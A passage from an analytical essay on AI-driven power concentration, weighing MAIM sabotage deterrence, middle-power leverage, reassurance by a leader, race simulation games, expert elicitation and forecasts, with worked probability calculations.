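Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals could see enough of each other's AI projects for threats of sabotage to work, because satellites can find large data centres and a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would let spies into most AI companies. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney disagree in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), where limited visibility is one of their main objections. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise.

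Part of this disagreement is about what a rival needs to see, because it can see a data centre without knowing what the chips inside are doing. A state that treated every large data centre as a target would have to threaten every large AI company all the time. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is building a forbidden model. They admit that these inspectors are speculative.

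The claim that data centres are vulnerable to physical attack is better supported. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and the data centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that sabotage would work reliably. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so a cyberattack might set them back only weeks. And a spy with enough access to damage a model can often steal it instead, which would narrow the gap with less risk of war.

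MAIM also requires the leaders to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against trying to secure AI companies against a superpower's spies, partly because rivals might attack before the defences were ready. They compare this to the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences so that each superpower remained exposed to the other's weapons. But a leader intent on dominance would be the least willing to leave itself exposed.

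### Daring to attack, and keeping it limited

A government also has to decide that an attack is worth the risk of war. Suppose it thinks a rival's project has a 10 percent chance of leading to domination, that an attack would halve this chance, and that war would be twice as bad as domination. It should attack only if the risk of war is below 2.5 percent. If it puts the chance of domination at 50 percent, it should accept a risk of up to 12.5 percent. Governments therefore become more willing to attack as the evidence gets stronger, but by the time the evidence is strong, the rival may have finished the model and copied it. States considering attacks on nuclear sites have faced the same dilemma.

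*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) questions the comparison between MAIM and mutual assured destruction. In a nuclear standoff, a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas under MAIM it has to strike a country that has attacked nobody. That is much closer to preventive war, which the United States rejected even when the Soviet Union had few or no nuclear weapons.

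Hendrycks and colleagues reply that superpowers won't accept a large disadvantage in AI, because their survival would be at stake. Researchers who have assessed the risk of preventive conflict disagree widely. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place Hendrycks at one extreme and Burdette and colleagues, who consider such conflict unlikely, at the other.

To keep an attack from growing into a war, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and avoid attacking those that only serve consumers. They prefer secret cyberattacks to missiles, and note that the results of a training run are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong, which makes sabotage easier to hide.

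Sabotage that can pass for an accident is a weaker deterrent. A developer that blames bad luck for a failed run will try again, and one that expects sabotage may blame a rival for an ordinary fault. Hendrycks and colleagues think general awareness of the threat would be enough, even if nobody could prove who had carried out a particular attack. That might work between governments that already believe in the threat. A sceptical government would probably have to see an attack succeed before it was convinced, and it might respond with force to an attack it recognised. Rendall and colleagues add that a government unaware of damage to its systems could enter a crisis overconfident.

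Given these objections, I think MAIM is more plausible as a way to delay dominance than as a guarantee against it. Spying and covert sabotage are inexpensive and deniable, so superpowers will probably try them. It is much less certain that they would go further if these fail, and a leader that doubted they would might race anyway.

### Middle powers

Most countries have neither a leading AI project nor the means to sabotage one. *Modelling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (Amadori et al., 2025) concludes that middle powers can't deter a superpower by acting alone. If there is a race, their safety depends on the winner avoiding a major war, keeping control of its AI and then respecting their sovereignty. With invented probabilities of 70, 70 and 50 percent for these conditions, all three would be met about 25 percent of the time.

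Amadori and colleagues therefore propose that middle powers agree to ban superintelligence at home and jointly put economic pressure on countries that refuse to join. Such a coalition has to overcome the free-rider problem that weakened earlier ones, and it needs reliable members. Suppose five countries supply a component, and the leader needs only one of them to keep selling. If each has an 80 percent chance of honouring an embargo, the chance that all five do so is only 33 percent. With a detection chance of 0.8 and a loss of 60, the expected punishment is 16, less than the temptation of 20. If an agreement raised each country's reliability to 95 percent, the expected punishment would be 37.

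Forethought sees more leverage in individual countries. Some control parts of the chip supply chain that the leader can't replace, such as the chipmaking machines made by the Dutch company ASML. Others, such as Britain and France, have nuclear submarines that could retaliate after a first strike. A sole supplier doesn't have to rely on four partners, but it would face any reprisals from the leader on its own.

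Suppliers and nuclear powers could both lose their leverage. A supplier's leverage shrinks as the leader builds stockpiles and factories. Nuclear leverage might last longer, but Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI could make nuclear-armed submarines easy to find. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such advances even if the attacker had superintelligence. If he is right, a middle power with these submarines could still resist conquest by a leader that had outgrown it economically. But it could hardly use nuclear threats to stop a leader from growing, because few people would believe them.

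### How a leader could reassure its rivals

A leader may be able to lower the risk of attack without giving up its lead. Patell and Guest explore how the United States could show that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could. They call this restraint, and it is meant to protect the United States from a preventive war.

Promises are a weak form of reassurance because an aggressive leading country could make the same promise as a peaceful one, then break it once it was strong enough. Normally a country that breaks its word suffers later, when others refuse to deal with it, but a dominant country might never need their cooperation. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Even a sincere promise may not last, because governments change and power can change the people who hold it.

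The companies' independence from government does little to reassure rival states. Chinese military researchers treated the success of Google DeepMind's Go-playing program as a sign of American state power, although a private company had built it.

Patell and Guest still think restraint could help, because rivals aren't sure that dominance is possible, that the United States will achieve it, or that the United States would use it to destroy them. Suppose a rival puts these chances at 30, 50 and 40 percent, and would attack if its risk of being destroyed were above 4 percent. Multiplying the chances gives a risk of 6 percent, so it attacks. If restraint halves the 40 percent chance, the risk falls to 3 percent and it doesn't attack. But if the rival were certain that the United States would achieve dominance, restraint would lower the risk only from 40 to 20 percent, and it would still attack.

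The strongest measures would make it hard or impossible for the United States to attack other countries' sovereignty, instead of only deterring it. Some of these depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. More modest steps include writing respect for sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow and changing how the US government uses those models.

Reassurance can raise the risk of dominance, because rivals who trust the leader may stop preparing to resist it. In the accounting scheme, suppose sincere restraint lowers the chance that the leader uses its lead from 0.5 to 0.3, but raises the chance that nobody stops it from 0.6 to 0.8. With the other two factors at 0.5 and 0.4, the risk falls from 6 to 4.8 percent. If the leader is only pretending, the chance that it uses its lead stays at 0.5 and the risk rises to 8 percent. Measures that physically limit the leader avoid this problem,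 which is a good reason to prefer them to promises.

### Races played by people

Nobody has observed a race to superintelligence, so researchers have used games to simulate one. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising held between 2020 and 2024. In this tabletop game, small teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies.

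In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked near the end to stop the leader from finishing. The attackers often used cyberattacks, but some used troops and, in a few games, nuclear weapons. Players rarely agreed to slow down, and when they did, somebody usually tried to cheat. Even so, one team seldom became dominant. Late in a few games, cyber power gave one side a decisive strategic advantage before anyone had built the most advanced AI, but more often several teams built it on the last turn.

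These patterns fit the fear that a trailing superpower would attack, but the game's rules may have produced some of them. Military and cyber power count towards winning, and the organisers sometimes ask each team in secret whether it wants to break an agreement. They can also announce an independent discovery, which helps other teams catch up. Most importantly, the players know when the game is about to end, so they can attack on the last turn without being punished later. A real race might end similarly if the winner could escape retaliation, but governments wouldn't know in advance when it would end.

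The evidence also comes from a narrow group. The three people who ran the games had helped design them and wrote the review. They had filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Many players worked in AI or were training to, and some sessions took place at conferences for people already worried about AI risk. American officials in Cold War games were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, so experienced officials might behave differently from these players.

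The game provides little evidence about middle powers. In early versions, teams that had neither advanced AI research nor the power to regulate it rarely affected the outcome, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that these teams also had few available moves. The outcome might differ in a game that let the Netherlands withhold chipmaking machines or France threaten retaliation.

Games are good at revealing moves that planners have overlooked and showing which moves tempt people under pressure. They can't provide the probability that China or the United States would attack. Organisers could get better evidence about what changes players' behaviour by varying the rules at random. For example, half the games might include a trusted inspection system or a coalition that could cut off the leader's supplies. With 43 games, however, the margin of error on the difference in attack rates would be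 nearly 30 percentage points, so only a very large effect would be detectable. Organisers would need several hundred games to detect an effect of 10 or 15 points, and that estimate would still apply only to people playing a game.

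## What the cases share, where they differ, and how to combine them

Like the results from the games, every estimate so far applies only to a certain kind of actor under a certain kind of pressure. The table compares the cases on the features most likely to matter when applying their results to AI. In the last column, "too strong" means the force would probably restrain a leading AI developer less than it restrained the target in that case.

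| Case | Force | Target's strength | Visibility | Speed of the race | Counterfactual | Parameter informed | Likely error for a leader in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND simulations | Follower's denial policies | Leader, five times richer | Complete | Up to 20 years | Exact, but simulated | Chance that a lead lasts | Unknown: Sytsma assumed the policies' strength |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Law | Mostly states without a bomb | Good at declared sites only | Years | Fair: matched non-members | Number of actors | Too strong |
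| Sanctions and alliance pressure | Counter-threat | Weaker, often dependent | Moderate | Years | Weak: before and after | Response, loss | Too strong |
| Attacks on reactors | Force | Weaker, no nuclear weapons | Moderate | Years | Weak: few cases | Length of delay | Too strong |
| Coalitions | Allied counter-threat | Strongest state | High for armies | Decades | Weak: strong leaders attract coalitions | Response | Too strong on how often they form, too weak on what they achieve |
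| American nuclear monopoly | Norm and counter-threat | Strongest state | Stockpile secret | Four years | None: one case | Chance of use | Too strong |
| Norm against conquest | Norm | All states | High | Decades | Weak: four causes at once | Chance of use | Too strong |
| Surveys on nuclear use | Norm | A nuclear power's public | Complete | None | Good: random assignment | Chance of use | Unclear |
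| Washington naval treaties | Law | Leading navies | High for ships | Years per ship | Fair: ships already approved | Detection, substitution | Too strong |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Law | Two superpowers | Very low | Years | Weak | Detection and its delay | Too weak for data centres |
| Chip export controls | Law | The follower | Partial | Months | None yet | Diffusion | Unknown |
| Patent licensing | Law | Leading companies | High | Years | Good: similar patents or fields | Diffusion | Too weak for model weights |
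| AI laws and pledges | Law, reputation | Leading companies | Partial | Months | None | Detection | Unknown |
| AI race games | Counter-threat | Both superpowers | Set by the organisers | Hours | None | Response | Probably too strong |

The cases with the best counterfactuals tend to be those whose targets least resemble a leader in AI. Researchers could find comparison groups for patents and non-nuclear states because there are many of both, but there has been only one nuclear monopolist.

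When a force clearly changed the target's behavior, the target usually either depended on whoever applied the force, as South Korea did, or gave up little, as Bell did. The Washington treaty is a partial exception because it restrained the likely winner of the naval race.

Half the rows have "too strong" or "probably too strong" in the last column. Errors in the same direction don't cancel, so averaging the cases would leave most of the bias.

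### Moving an estimate to a new setting

The usual starting point is a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one for their average to be informative. The choice of class can change that average a lot. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 25 years. They asked only about plausible candidates, and the answer turned out to be yes for 5 of 42 questions, or 12 percent. If they had asked about all 200 or so countries both times, the same bomb tests would have produced a rate of about 1.5 percent.

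The range of estimates is wider for dominance. The probability is near zero when estimated from Europe since 1495, but high when estimated from the ancient and non-European systems that Kaufman and colleagues studied. A narrower class, such as states that were the first to build a decisive weapon, would fit AI better but might have only one member. It is safer to estimate the probability from two or three classes and report every result.

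An effect measured in one setting should also shrink when we apply it to another that may be different. Statisticians often do this with a weighted average of the measurement and an initial guess:

New estimate = (w × m + w₀ × m₀) / (w + w₀), where w = 1/(s² + t²) and w₀ = 1/s₀²

Here m is the measured effect, s is its standard error, m₀ is the initial guess, s₀ is the uncertainty in that guess, and t is how much the effect tends to vary between settings.

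In Sagan and Valentino's survey, support for a strike was 12 points lower when the weapon was nuclear, with a standard error of about 5. Suppose we want to estimate the same effect for presidents, starting from a guess of zero with an uncertainty of 10 points. Let t be our uncertainty, also in points, about how much the effect differs between presidents and survey respondents. If the two groups were just alike, t would be zero and the new estimate would be 9.6 points. If t is 15, the estimate falls to 3.4. Even a perfectly precise survey would raise it only to 3.7, so surveying more of the public would barely help. Finding out how officials differ from the public would help far more.

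The value of t is a judgment, but past variation gives a rough minimum of about 13 percentage points. That is the standard deviation of three results from the patent studies, which found increases of about 17 and 25 percent, and no increase in telecommunications. All three results concern patent licensing, and sharing model weights differs from that in more ways than licensing telephone patents differs from licensing chemical patents.

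The formula is for differences whose direction we don't know. Where the table gives a direction, we should first shift the estimate that way, using judgment to decide how far.

### Asking experts

Structured expert elicitation is a way to collect such judgments. The organisers define each quantity precisely and ask every expert for a range as well as a best guess. They then combine the answers, most simply by giving each expert equal weight. In SHELF, a common alternative, the experts discuss their differences and agree on a joint answer.

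Roger Cooke's Classical Model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the organisers already know. An expert scores well by giving narrow ranges that still contain the truth as often as they should. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, reviewed 33 applications and found that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. Weighting by performance gave more accurate and informative results than equal weighting. In 26 of the 33 studies, it also did better on questions left out of the scoring.

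Asking experts for ranges may help more than weighting them by performance. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, used data from 530 experts to compare several ways of reaching a single best estimate. Combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights was 46 percent better than combining only their middle values, and performance weights raised the improvement to 65 percent. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, warns that single-number forecasts produce errors so extreme that averaging more of them may not bring the result closer to a stable value.

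Researchers dispute how many test questions the method needs. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's objection that ten are too few and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated eight experts and 20 test questions. Simple performance weights reduced the error on new questions by 13 to 19 percent compared with equal weights. Weights optimised on the test questions gained little or nothing, because almost all the weight went to one or two experts.

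Evidence from world politics is mixed on whether specialists forecast better than others. Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better. Specialists in nuclear proliferation averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. On border changes and secession, specialists did no better than the rest (0.097 against 0.092). Experts may therefore be more useful for estimating how many states will enter a race than for estimating whether a leader will seize territory. But the study had only about 15 proliferation specialists, and its probability scale used steps of ten percentage points. Anyone who thought a risk was 3 percent had to enter zero, which would be a serious flaw in a survey about dominance.

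Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, some of them "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) describes a more recent miss, in which top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year. Forecasters who underestimate the pace of AI may also underestimate the chance of a large lead, because a lead of the same number of months is a larger gap in capability when progress is faster.

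The median forecast in the tournament was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to their views on long-term risks. Testing forecasters on questions about the next two years might therefore not show whom to trust about whether one actor will dominate.

### What forecasters expect

In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report the results of a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. Between April and June 2026, 362 people responded. Of these, 46 percent expected the ability to build frontier AI to be concentrated in 2035, and 54 percent expected it to be widespread. Concentration was expected by 61 percent of respondents aged 35 to 49, compared with 32 percent of those aged 65 or over.

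The 46 percent is a share of respondents, not a probability. "Concentrated" meant two or three actors, who might well be able to check one another. Most respondents were based in North America.

In June 2026, forecasters on the forecasting website Metaculus estimated a 9 percent chance that the US and China would agree to limit frontier AI before 2029, and a 23 percent chance that the US government would take control of an American AI company or project by then. They made both estimates before that autumn's talks between the US and Chinese governments.

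Forecasts are higher when a treaty is defined more loosely. In August 2025, the forecasts on Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), which counts any treaty that controls or monitors AI development, were 17 percent by 2030 and 36 percent by 2040. The forecast on another Metaculus question, about signing such a treaty, was 26 percent for 2030, but only two people had answered it.

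Domestic restraints look more likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count toward the forecast because Anthropic had already released them. The experts also gave a roughly 25 percent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of eight large democracies will become authoritarian by 2040.

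None of these figures is the probability that one actor will end up dominant. *Extreme power concentration*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls some of the mechanisms "decently likely", which one reader might take to mean 20 percent and another 60 percent.

Even a good forecast of what will follow a treaty wouldn't measure the treaty's effect. Alexander makes the same point about conditional forecasts in general, which predict what will happen if something else does. The problem is again selection, because the United States and China are more likely to sign a treaty if neither is close to dominance.

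### A calculation with invented inputs

Suppose the chance of a large lead is 0.5, the chance that it lasts is 0.6, the chance that the leader uses it is 0.5, and the chance that nobody stops the leader is 0.8. Under the accounting scheme, the risk of dominance is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12.

If a norm halves the chance that the leader uses its lead, the risk falls from 12 to 6 percent. If threats instead lower the chance that the leader goes unstopped from 0.8 to 0.6, the risk falls to 9 percent. With both, it falls to 4.5 percent. That is a reduction of 7.5 points, less than the 9 points from adding the two separate reductions, because the sum counts twice the cases that the norm prevents but the threats would have stopped anyway.

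How the 7.5 points are divided between the norm and the threats depends on which is added first. If the norm comes first, it gets 6 points and the threats get 1.5. If the threats come first, they get 3 and the norm gets 4.5. The Shapley method averages over both orders, which gives the norm 5.25 points and the threats 2.25.

These shares don't show how much the risk would rise if a government gave up one of the forces. Losing only the norm would raise it by 4.5 points, and losing only the threats would raise it by 1.5 points. The shares also depend on which other forces are in the calculation. If we add a law that cuts the chance of a lasting lead from 0.6 to 0.45, the norm's share falls to about 4.6 points, even though the norm works as before.

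The next table varies one input at a time, over ranges that are also invented. In the fifth row, the threats still make it a quarter less likely that nobody stops the leader.

| Input varied | Range | Risk with neither force | Risk with both | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12% | 4.5% | 7.5 |
| Large lead arises | 0.1 to 0.9 | 2.4% to 21.6% | 0.9% to 8.1% | 1.5 to 13.5 |
| Lead lasts | 0.2 to 0.9 | 4% to 18% | 1.5% to 6.8% | 2.5 to 11.3 |
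| Leader uses it | 0.2 to 0.8 | 4.8% to 19.2% | 1.8% to 7.2% | 3 to 12 |
| Nobody stops the leader | 0.6 to 0.95 | 9% to 14.3% | 3.4% to 5.3% | 5.6 to 8.9 |
| Norm's cut in the chance of use | 0 to 75% | 12% | 9% to 2.3% | 3 to 9.8 |
| Threats' cut in the chance that nobody stops the leader | 0 to 60% | 12% | 6% to 2.4% | 6 to 9.6 |

Doubling any of the four factors doubles the risk, so the factors we know least about matter most. The chance of a large lead has the widest range, so research on whether AI progress speeds up further progress could do more to establish how much a norm helps than research on the norm itself. The risk without either force is 0.24 percent if all four factors are at the low end of their ranges and 62 percent if all are at the high end.

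Estimates can also easily go wrong if experts aren't asked for the chance that a large lead lasts given that one has arisen. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be explosive or slow. In the explosive case, the chance of a large lead is 0.9 and the chance that it lasts is also 0.9. In the slow case, these chances are 0.1 and 0.3. An expert who averages each chance across the two cases will report 0.5 and 0.6, the inputs used above. But nine-tenths of large leads arise in the explosive case, so the chance that a lead lasts once it has arisen is 0.84. This raises the risk from 12 percent to 16.8 percent.

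### When the forces affect one another

The calculation assumes that each force changes only its own factor, but threats may also drive a project into secrecy, as the Osirak raid did in Iraq. Suppose half of all leaders respond by hiding their projects, and the chance that nobody stops a hidden project is 0.9. The average chance that nobody stops the leader then rises from 0.6 to 0.75, so the threats remove less than one point of risk instead of three.

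A threatened leader might also hurry. If this raised the chance of a large lead from 0.5 to 0.7, the risk would be 12.6 percent, slightly higher than with no threats. In the CFR survey, 53 percent of respondents thought a US–China conflict would concentrate AI capabilities further. Brandt and Segal suggest that both governments might invest more and guard their advances more closely. A threat short of conflict could have a milder form of the same effect.

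Laws can make threats more credible. A treaty that limits the size of training runs, for example, gives other states a definite violation to respond to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes combining such a limit with verification by a coalition led by the United States and China. Suppose the law has no effect by itself, but the chance that nobody stops the leader falls to 0.6 with threats alone and to 0.4 with threats backed by the law. The risk of one dominant actor is then 12 percent with neither measure or with the law alone, 9 percent with threats alone and 6 percent with both. The Shapley method credits the law with 1.5 points of the 6-point reduction, all of which depends on the threats.

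However, 43 percent of the CFR respondents thought that a binding treaty would concentrate AI capabilities, possibly because they imagined something like nuclear arms control, which limits the number of actors. If the treaty protected the leader's position and so raised the probability of a lasting lead from 0.6 to 0.9, the risk with both forces would return to 9 percent, the same as with threats alone.

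A norm can backfire if rivals distrust the country promoting it. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment says China's government sees calls to slow AI down as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. American appeals for restraint could therefore make a treaty less likely.

Because of these interactions, a model needs a separate probability for each combination of forces. Two forces have four combinations and ten have 1,024, far more than any panel of experts would agree to assess. According to Alexander, AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary questions and could assess that many cheaply. But they did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, and the experts he spoke to think they still trail the best human forecasters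 on such questions. The institute is now testing them on the strategy game Freeciv, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.
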